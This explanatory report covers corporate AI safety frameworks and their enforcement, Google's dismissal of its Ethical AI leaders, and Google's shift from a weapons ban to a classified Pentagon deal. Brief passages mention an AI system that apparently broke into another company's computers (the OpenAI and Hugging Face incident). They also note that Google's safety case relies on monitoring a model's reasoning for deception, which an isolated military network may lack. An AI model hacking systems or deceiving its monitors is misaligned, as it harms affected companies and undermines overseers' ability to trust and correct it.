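Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) legally required companies to follow their frameworks from January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had presented it as a transparency measure for the largest AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

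The law applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but outsiders can't tell from Ergo's published size whether it meets the computing test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. If Ergo used all 1.1 trillion parameters for every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 15 trillion tokens. But Ergo is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them, it would need about 150 trillion tokens.

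A large developer that the law covers must do the following:

- It must publish a framework that explains its thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and use of outside assessors, and it must follow that framework.
- When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of any role outside evaluators played.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
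- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them.

If a future Nova model crossed the cyber threshold and Amazon released it without the promised safeguards, California's attorney general could sue Amazon for breaking its own framework, assuming SB 53 covers the company. But the law leaves companies largely free to choose their commitments, so Amazon could instead weaken the framework before releasing the model, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

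The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Amazon's average sales per minute in 2024. The fine alone is unlikely to deter Amazon, but a lawsuit could force it to hand over internal documents, which might matter more.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, either to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who doesn't qualify but came across the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

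New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Like the Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms, these duties require companies to assess and reduce serious risks. Amazon has signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they are meeting the Act's requirements.

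The code's chapter on safety and security requires companies to write a framework, submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents. METR (2025) wrote an example of such a framework, with independent outside assessments and deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on severity. The code gives companies less freedom than SB 53 because it names four risks that every company must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Amazon's 2025 framework has no threshold for manipulation.

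Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Amazon's 2024 sales is about $19 billion. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an evaluation by an Irish research group, Amazon last updated its summary for that model on 27 July, six days before the Commission's powers began. Amazon may have been responding to the deadline, though the timing could be a coincidence.

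### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined anyone under these rules yet. The closest case is California's investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The state subpoenaed the company on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It is unclear whether the investigation is based on SB 53.

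Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Most of the incidents companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and an AI system can break into another company's computers without causing any of these.

### Companies that write their own limits

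An obvious objection is that companies write the thresholds they are held to. Amazon decided which capabilities count as critical, chose the tests and the outside reviewers, and judged the results. It has a strong commercial interest in finding each model safe. California's SB 53 leaves most of this arrangement in place. The law became weaker after the industry lobbied against it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

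One reply is that a company that set much laxer limits than its peers would stand out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published frameworks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the biological thresholds in such documents are typically slight variations on one idea, which is whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Developers also know their models best, and they can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can.

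This reply is fairly strong on the definitions but weaker on where the limit is set, because the Forum is an industry body and its members could all agree on a limit that suits them. It also does little to solve the problem with Nova Premier, where the threshold was sensible but the biology tests could not show whether the model had crossed it. Outside evaluators who could test the model without its filters, and publish their findings without Amazon's approval, would help more than a better definition. SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The EU's code generally requires them for models with systemic risk, with exceptions.

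## Google's dispute with its Ethical AI research team

In-house researchers can find faults in a company's AI that outsiders would miss, but their employer can stop them from publishing what they find. In 2020, members of Google's Ethical AI team wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, AI models trained on huge amounts of text. Google had invented the design behind these models and used one in its search engine, its main source of income. Managers ordered the Google authors to withdraw the paper, and within about three months neither of the team's leaders still worked at Google.

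### The team and its influence

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led about a dozen people in Google Brain, a research division. Gebru had co-written an influential 2018 study showing that commercial face analysis made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on white men. Samy Bengio managed the groups that included the team, whose members came to see him as an ally, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Jeff Dean ran Google's AI research.

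The Ethical AI team did research and gave advice, and other specialists envied its freedom to criticise common practices in AI. It could not stop a product launch, and a separate group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed products against Google's AI principles. The Ethical AI team's influence therefore depended heavily on what it could publish.

### The paper on language models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models can be too big. Its joint first authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru. The paper mostly reviews other people's research.

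"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental effects of training language models. One study had estimated that training a model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what an average person emits in 57 years. That was an extreme case. Training BERT, the Google model used in search, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues were also concerned that people harmed by climate change may not benefit from these models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

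The next concern is that even a huge collection of web text may not represent everyone. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. Developers cleaned one large dataset by dropping every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This probably also removed many pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

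Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document, which would have severely limited the size of training datasets. The training data for GPT-3 came to 570 gigabytes. If a worker could skim and describe one megabyte (about a long novel) per hour, documenting it all would take 285 years of full-time work. Sampling would be much faster, but it could miss the rare material that does the most harm.

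Finally, the paper warns that fluent text misleads people. A language model learns which words tend to go together, but Bender and colleagues argue that it has no access to their meaning, hence the phrase "stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning and may trust the result too much. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation rendered his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so it did not raise the suspicion that a garbled one might have.

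"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also questioned whether ever larger models would bring researchers closer to machines that understand language. That doubt has held up poorly, since later models built on the same basic approach can do far more than most researchers expected in 2020. The warning that models can make errors in fluent text has held up much better. The paper's recommendations, such as planning for risks before building a model, were fairly moderate, but they challenged the direction of Google's investment.

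### How Google reviewed its scientists' papers

Google's researchers needed internal approval before submitting a paper to a journal or conference. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in December 2020 that, according to eight current and former employees, Google used the standard review to check for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under a "sensitive topics" review added earlier that year, Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on dozens of subjects. These included China, the oil industry, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services.

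A draft paper on recommendation systems raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version instead mentioned that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google replied that it did not object to the subject and had corrected legal terms that the paper used inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers also cut "breach", but not why they changed "concerns",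 which is not a legal term.

### The order to withdraw

Gebru described what happened to her paper in an email to an internal group for women and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the email in full. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. In November her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it by the 27th. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. She sent a detailed reply, which she said managers ignored. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that she also refused to take her name off the paper.

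Dean gave staff a different account, saying that the researchers had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers from several departments then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Both accounts of the timing could be true, because telling the public relations staff early was not a formal submission. Dean's criticism of the content may also have had some basis. He later said it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was probably referring to the 284 tonnes, in which case the right figure would be about three tonnes. An error that large would badly weaken the paper's most striking example, but not its arguments about data or fluency.

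Other evidence makes it hard to believe that quality was the only reason for the order to retract the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though it argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked Le Roux's papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper soon after Gebru left. A wrong number or a missing citation is normally a reason to revise a paper, but the order did not allow revision.

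Google had a legitimate concern that readers might take a paper by its employees as the company's view. Adding a disclaimer or leaving out the company's name would have addressed this, but Google went further and made employees remove their own names. According to its acknowledgements, the published paper had seven authors, but only four names appear at the top, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through an attorney that Google had ordered her real name removed.

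### Resignation or dismissal

Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying. According to Dean, she asked for the exact feedback and the identities of everyone consulted, and wrote that she would leave and work on an end date if Google did not provide them. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

On 2 December 2020 Gebru wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her. She later clarified that nobody had used the word "fired", according to CNN Business' *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. She had wanted to agree on a last day after her holiday, but Google ended her employment immediately, saying that her email to the women's group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. In that email she had also told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because they made no difference.

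Gebru's description is closer to what happened. She had offered to leave on an agreed date, but Google chose the date alone and cut off her email before she returned. The wording probably mattered little to other researchers at Google, who could see that a team leader had challenged the withdrawal of a paper and lost her job within weeks. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her removal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

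### Mitchell's dismissal

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her work email. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. Google dismissed her on 19 February. It said a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021)).

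KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* reports that Mitchell said most of those allegations were news to her. She also wrote that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's of how Google treated critical research, because many companies would dismiss a manager who copied colleagues' private data, whatever the motive, and Google did not publish its evidence. The result for the team was the same, and Bengio resigned in April.

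### What Google changed afterwards

Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit on the day it dismissed Mitchell, and did not release the findings. Dean told staff that the company should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity". Most of the changes he announced concerned personnel. For example, human resources staff would review sensitive departures, and diversity would count in vice-presidents' performance reviews.

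Dean also admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google Research began testing a questionnaire that would sort projects by risk, so that most papers would need no extra vetting. This could make the process more predictable, but the company would still have the final say over the most important papers.

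The team moved into a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice-president who reported to Dean. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the change, which put ten teams under one executive, as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on ethics. In May Google said it would double its ethics staff. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager, told Tech Brew (2021) that the company wanted "to look ethical without actually changing their business practices", a practice known as ethics washing. A year later two former employees, Hanna and Baker, said they had seen little progress on the company's other promises, including clearer rules for sensitive research (Tech Brew, 2022). Both were critics of Google, but the company had published little to contradict them.

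### The group that could block products

The Responsible Innovation team had the power over products that the Ethical AI team lacked. Jen Gennai, who helped write Google's AI principles, set it up in 2018 with specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team had about 30 members and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reports that it stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis tools that people could have used to make deepfakes.

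The reviewers also persuaded Google to limit how its chatbot Bard used personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as a person. Bender and colleagues had warned about much the same problem in their paper, but its publication did not oblige anyone at Google to act, and the company went on building larger models.

The ethics reviewers' power also had limits. Most teams did not have to request an ethics review, although every project had to pass a privacy review. Blake Lemoine, then at Google, told Tech Brew in 2022 that YouTube and Safe Search sought ethics reviews but were exceptions. Outsiders could see little of what the group decided, so they could not check whether it had let through something it should have stopped. Blocking a Google product also did not stop another company from releasing a similar one, whereas researchers can warn the whole industry by publishing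 a paper.

Freedom to publish and power over products are separate safeguards, and a company can grant one without the other. Twitter let its ethics team publish embarrassing findings about how it ranked posts, but did not change the ranking. Google gave its Responsible Innovation team some power to block products while restricting what its researchers could write. The power to block a product is more useful for preventing harm from that product, but reviewers look for harms they know about, and they often learn of these from researchers who were free to describe them.

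In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division, and some members feared that their work would shift towards protecting the company. In January 2024 the team's leader, Jen Gennai, left that role, and Google transferred 90% of the staff to trust and safety (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). A Google spokesperson said this would strengthen the work by placing it in a team already involved in product reviews. By then, a council at DeepMind had taken over reviews of Google's most advanced models.

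When Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, its responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, away from the people building the main models. At the time, workers were saying that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023). A year later, Google moved those teams to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", it wrote in *Building for our AI future*.

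In August 2026 Google reversed direction and decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, a division whose work includes lobbying, in a reorganisation planned for early September (DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026)). The team tests whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

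## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Google's internal argument over military customers has lasted longer than its dispute with its Ethical AI team over what researchers could publish. In June 2018 Google promised in writing not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. It removed the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

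### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, as one step in choosing targets. Google developed some of the technology. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. The petition eventually had about 4,000 signatures, and the protest led Google not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

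Days after confirming that it would not renew, Google published seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The same document listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
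- Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone else to do so.
- Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance in violation of internationally accepted norms.
- Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons clause was narrower than it sounds. It might not have covered Maven, the project that led to it, because Google could have argued that Maven's main purpose was to save analysts from watching hours of video. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge also had a gap for general-purpose products. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that while the pledge was in force, Google had a cloud contract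 with Israel, Project Nimbus, which supplies AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers.

But the pledge did more than improve Google's image. It led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a former research scientist there (Turner, 2026).

Google's own staff decided what the list meant in practice. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to it. In 2019 Google set up an external advisory council on AI and cancelled it within days. The list in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) carries a warning that it "may evolve", which the 2018 announcement did not include. The 2023 report also named government work and surveillance among the areas ethics reviewers paid particular attention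 to.

### What changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the list with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new version, Google's *AI Principles*, differs from the old one as follows:

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
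| Breaches of international law and human rights | Ruled out where they are the technology's purpose | Oversight and due diligence to keep work in line with both |
| Harm in general | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Much the same test |
| Unfair bias | A separate objective, with a list of sensitive characteristics | One phrase in a clause on testing |
| Accountability to people | Feedback, explanations, appeal and human control | Human oversight and feedback |
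| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | A general promise to promote privacy and security |
| Harmful uses by others | Google will try to limit them, considering purpose, scale and its own role | Safeguards against harmful outcomes |

The most important change replaced a ban with a balancing test. Suppose an army asks Google for software that picks targets out of drone video. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer who decided that the software's main purpose was to help injure people had to reject it, whatever its benefits. Under the 2025 text, the reviewer weighs those benefits against the risks. A manager who wants the contract can argue, perhaps correctly, that better targeting would kill fewer civilians, but the outcome now depends on who does the weighing and how much they want the sale.

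Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave Google's reasons in the company's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

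The first two reasons are weak grounds for dropping the ban. A general-purpose technology has more harmful uses than a specialised one, so if anything it needs clearer limits. A risk management framework sets out how to assess a use, so a company can follow it closely while building weapons. The national security argument is more serious, because a complete ban on weapons would rule out missile defence, which even Turner thinks Google should be free to support. But Google could have added exceptions to the weapons clause, and the argument doesn't explain why Google also removed the surveillance clause.

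Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google made the change weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and critics pointed to this timing. When a reporter asked about the deleted promises, a spokesperson referred to the blog post, which did not mention them. The timing suggests that Google may have been responding to the new government, but it might have made the change anyway.

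Turner's more basic objection is that a promise to weigh benefits against risks is hardly a principle, since any company could make it and then do what it liked. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later when the benefits look large. His objection goes a little too far, because a balancing test can still stop a project if the people applying it are independent enough.

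### How Google reviews launches and military projects

The Launch Review forum approves DeepMind's models, while the applications that run on them go through Google's launch software and a central team's risk reviews. Some also go to forums that specialise in one kind of application. Executives with expertise in responsible AI review the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Requirements vary by product. For example, a video generator must mark its output so that others can identify it as AI-generated, and a product for minors may need parental controls.

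Outside testers of Gemini 3, released in 2025, included Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, and Google published a report on why it considered the model safe to release. A specialist red team also ran more than 350 exercises that year across text, images, audio and video. Google says the AGI Futures Council, which only gives advice, deals with long-term matters such as technical safety, international standards and how to spread the benefits of very advanced AI.

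This process works well for checking whether a model gives dangerous answers, but less well for a military contract, where the model may work as intended and the concern is what the customer does with it. After a launch, Google looks for misuse partly by examining logs and user reports, which it normally could not see if the model ran on a classified network.

Google reviews some military projects on ethical grounds. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The Pentagon wanted technology that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems, according to SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*. Google's proposal advanced, but the company withdrew on 11 February. Internal records show that it withdrew after an ethics review, although Google officially blamed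 a lack of resources (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)).

The withdrawal suggests that a reviewer could still stop a weapons project a year after Google removed its written ban. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the AI company best known for resisting the Pentagon, had applied to do the work Google refused. The public learned of Google's decision only through a leak. Keeping an ethical refusal secret can avoid annoying a customer, but it also leaves staff without a precedent to cite next time.

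### The agreement on classified networks

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing "any lawful use".

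Anthropic, then the only company with AI models running on classified networks, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Platformer reported that the Pentagon threatened to invoke a wartime production law. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, but its rivals could now see what might happen if they refused too.

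Google signed a deal on 27 April 2026 allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Four days later the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. It said they would supply AI for "lawful operational use".

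Nobody has published Google's contract for classified work. Outsiders know its terms mainly from a report by The Information, which Reuters could not verify. According to that report, the parties agree that the military "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance inside the United States, without suitable human oversight and control. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions (The Jerusalem Post). Google reportedly also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)).

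The contract's wording may restrict little. For example, an intelligence analyst could buy phone location records from a data broker and ask Gemini to list everyone who attended three or more protests. Legal experts say that US agencies may lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI. The contract discourages mass surveillance, but it uses the weaker "should not" rather than "must not", and the analyst could say that checking the list by hand counts as human oversight. If Gemini's filter blocked the request, the government could ask Google to change it.

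Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, thinks Google would then have to comply. He told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee. The comparison is therefore uncertain, but on the available evidence Google accepted the weaker terms.

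A Google spokesperson defended the company's deal with the Pentagon for AI use in classified projects as "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its government work. Google says it provides only API access, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model, with "industry-standard practices and terms" (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

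A supplier can normally check API requests for misuse. Turner makes the reasonable guess that Google couldn't do so here, because a classified military network would probably run Gemini on its own isolated servers. If so, Google would have to learn of any misuse from leaks or the press, as Microsoft did before it cut off some services to an Israeli military customer in 2025. Turner adds that the isolated network may have no one trained to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and he expects Google's own safety arguments to rely on that check.

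A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Beatrice Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was more worried that the deal would set a precedent, because its terms will be hard to tighten once more capable models arrive.

### The letter and the proposal from inside

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that this was the only way to be sure nobody misused Google's AI. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, but it did not announce the deal internally, and the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of it.

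Turner had spent two months trying a different approach. He thought Google would not mind losing 100 ordinary engineers but might listen to a few people it could not replace. The most promising was Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and DeepMind had also signed it. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act, and in March he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit.

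Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the terms that Google should offer the Pentagon. It ruled out using AI to choose targets without human control or to profile people indiscriminately, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud, the division that sells them. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days, and executives could overrule it. If they did, an annual report to all AI employees would have to disclose this.

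The plan's review body could have made the Pentagon deal more embarrassing to sign, but could not have blocked it. When Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. As far as Turner knows, they never did. Meanwhile, senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders would not accept an "all lawful use" contract.

Turner admits that the Pentagon would probably have refused his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away. His essay is the fullest account of the negotiations from inside Google, but it was written by someone who lost the argument. He says that readers can't verify his descriptions of other people and should weigh them accordingly. The public record supports his account of the main events, including Dean's signature and the signing of the deal.

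### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

After the signing, Hassabis told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner, who replied that Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the ban on weapons. Hassabis has a point if he meant the balancing test, since both versions require benefits to substantially outweigh risks. But the 2018 version also banned some uses even if they passed that test, and those bans were gone by 2026. Staff who had joined because of the earlier promise had good reason to feel misled.

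It is also hard to see how Google could apply the test to this contract. A reviewer has to know roughly what the customer will do to weigh benefits against risks, but the Pentagon can use Gemini for any lawful purpose without telling Google. At most, the company could have weighed the likely uses before it signed.

Hassabis and Turner disagree about what makes a company keep its word. Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Hassabis later concluded that an independent board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to have trusted people present when executives made decisions. Turner answers that those people face the same pressure as a board, and that they also own shares in the company and feel loyal to colleagues. He adds that nobody outside can see what they argued for. The Pentagon contract supports Turner's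 view, because Hassabis and Dean were both senior executives at the time and the contract's reported limits are not binding. They may have prevented something worse, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### Resignations

Few people are known to have left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in protest in June, as *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported. Turner also left, and in July knew of nobody else who had done so for that reason. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined in 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. In a farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC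 report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

Dean left in August with three other leading researchers to found a startup. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge but found no public sign that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind the same week and became its chairman. Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) attributes the upheaval at DeepMind to the problems in its title, so neither departure is good evidence of a protest.

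### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The 2026 protest was much smaller than the 2018 protest over Maven. It drew about 1,000 signatures, compared with 4,000, and led to a handful of known resignations, compared with dozens. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, says that Google learned from that episode. It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs and the prospect that AI will replace engineers have also made people more cautious. These changes probably explain much of the difference.

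It is less clear that a larger protest would have succeeded. A few senior researchers had the most power to stop the deal, and the weak job market did not affect them. Pichai tried in several meetings to persuade Dean and the three others to stay, according to a news report that Turner quotes. Nobody of that standing is known to have threatened to resign over the contract, so Turner's theory that one such threat would have been enough is untested.

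The loss of the written pledge can't be the main reason either. Employees defeated Maven before Google had any AI principles, and the drone review succeeded after Google had dropped its ban on weapons. The pledge would still have helped in 2026, because Google would have had to explain how an "any lawful use" contract fitted a promise not to build weapons, or delete the promise during a public fight. Removing it a year earlier, when no particular contract was in dispute, made the later decision easier.

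Refusing had also become much riskier. In 2018 the Pentagon responded by finding another supplier, but in 2026 it tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Google had more to lose, because it had large government sales and was fighting the government in antitrust cases. This risk is a strong explanation for why Google signed at all, but it explains the terms less well, since OpenAI was under the same pressure and seems to have kept more control. It also can't explain why Google dropped its pledge and took a contract worth up to $200 million, because it did both months before the Pentagon began threatening Anthropic.

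Other companies could do the work in both 2018 and 2026, so competition explains less of Google's change in position than it might seem. Google left Maven in 2018 even though Palantir was able to take it over. In 2026, Google could argue that refusing would not have kept AI out of classified networks, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

The views of Google's own leaders had probably changed most. In 2018 they were willing to give up a military contract to settle a dispute with their staff. By February 2025 they were arguing in public that AI companies should support national security, and they had little reason to give way to employees who disagreed. Staff pressure may still have had some effect on the Pentagon's side of the negotiation. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because Maven and the brief that Dean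 and others had signed suggested the company might back out again.

The kind of product mattered too. Google left the drone contest and signed the classified deal within three months of each other, under the same executives and government. The drone project required Google to develop technology specifically for autonomous weapons, so reviewers could see what they were being asked to approve. Gemini was an existing general-purpose model, and its harmful uses were only possibilities. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* concluded that Google had drawn its line between these two kinds of work, which was not the line its employees had asked for. That distinction is consistent with the February 2025 post, in which Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom work or relied on widely available technology. Leaving the contest was also much easier, because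 the Pentagon had other entrants and had not threatened to punish anyone who withdrew.

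## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and its review of sensitive uses

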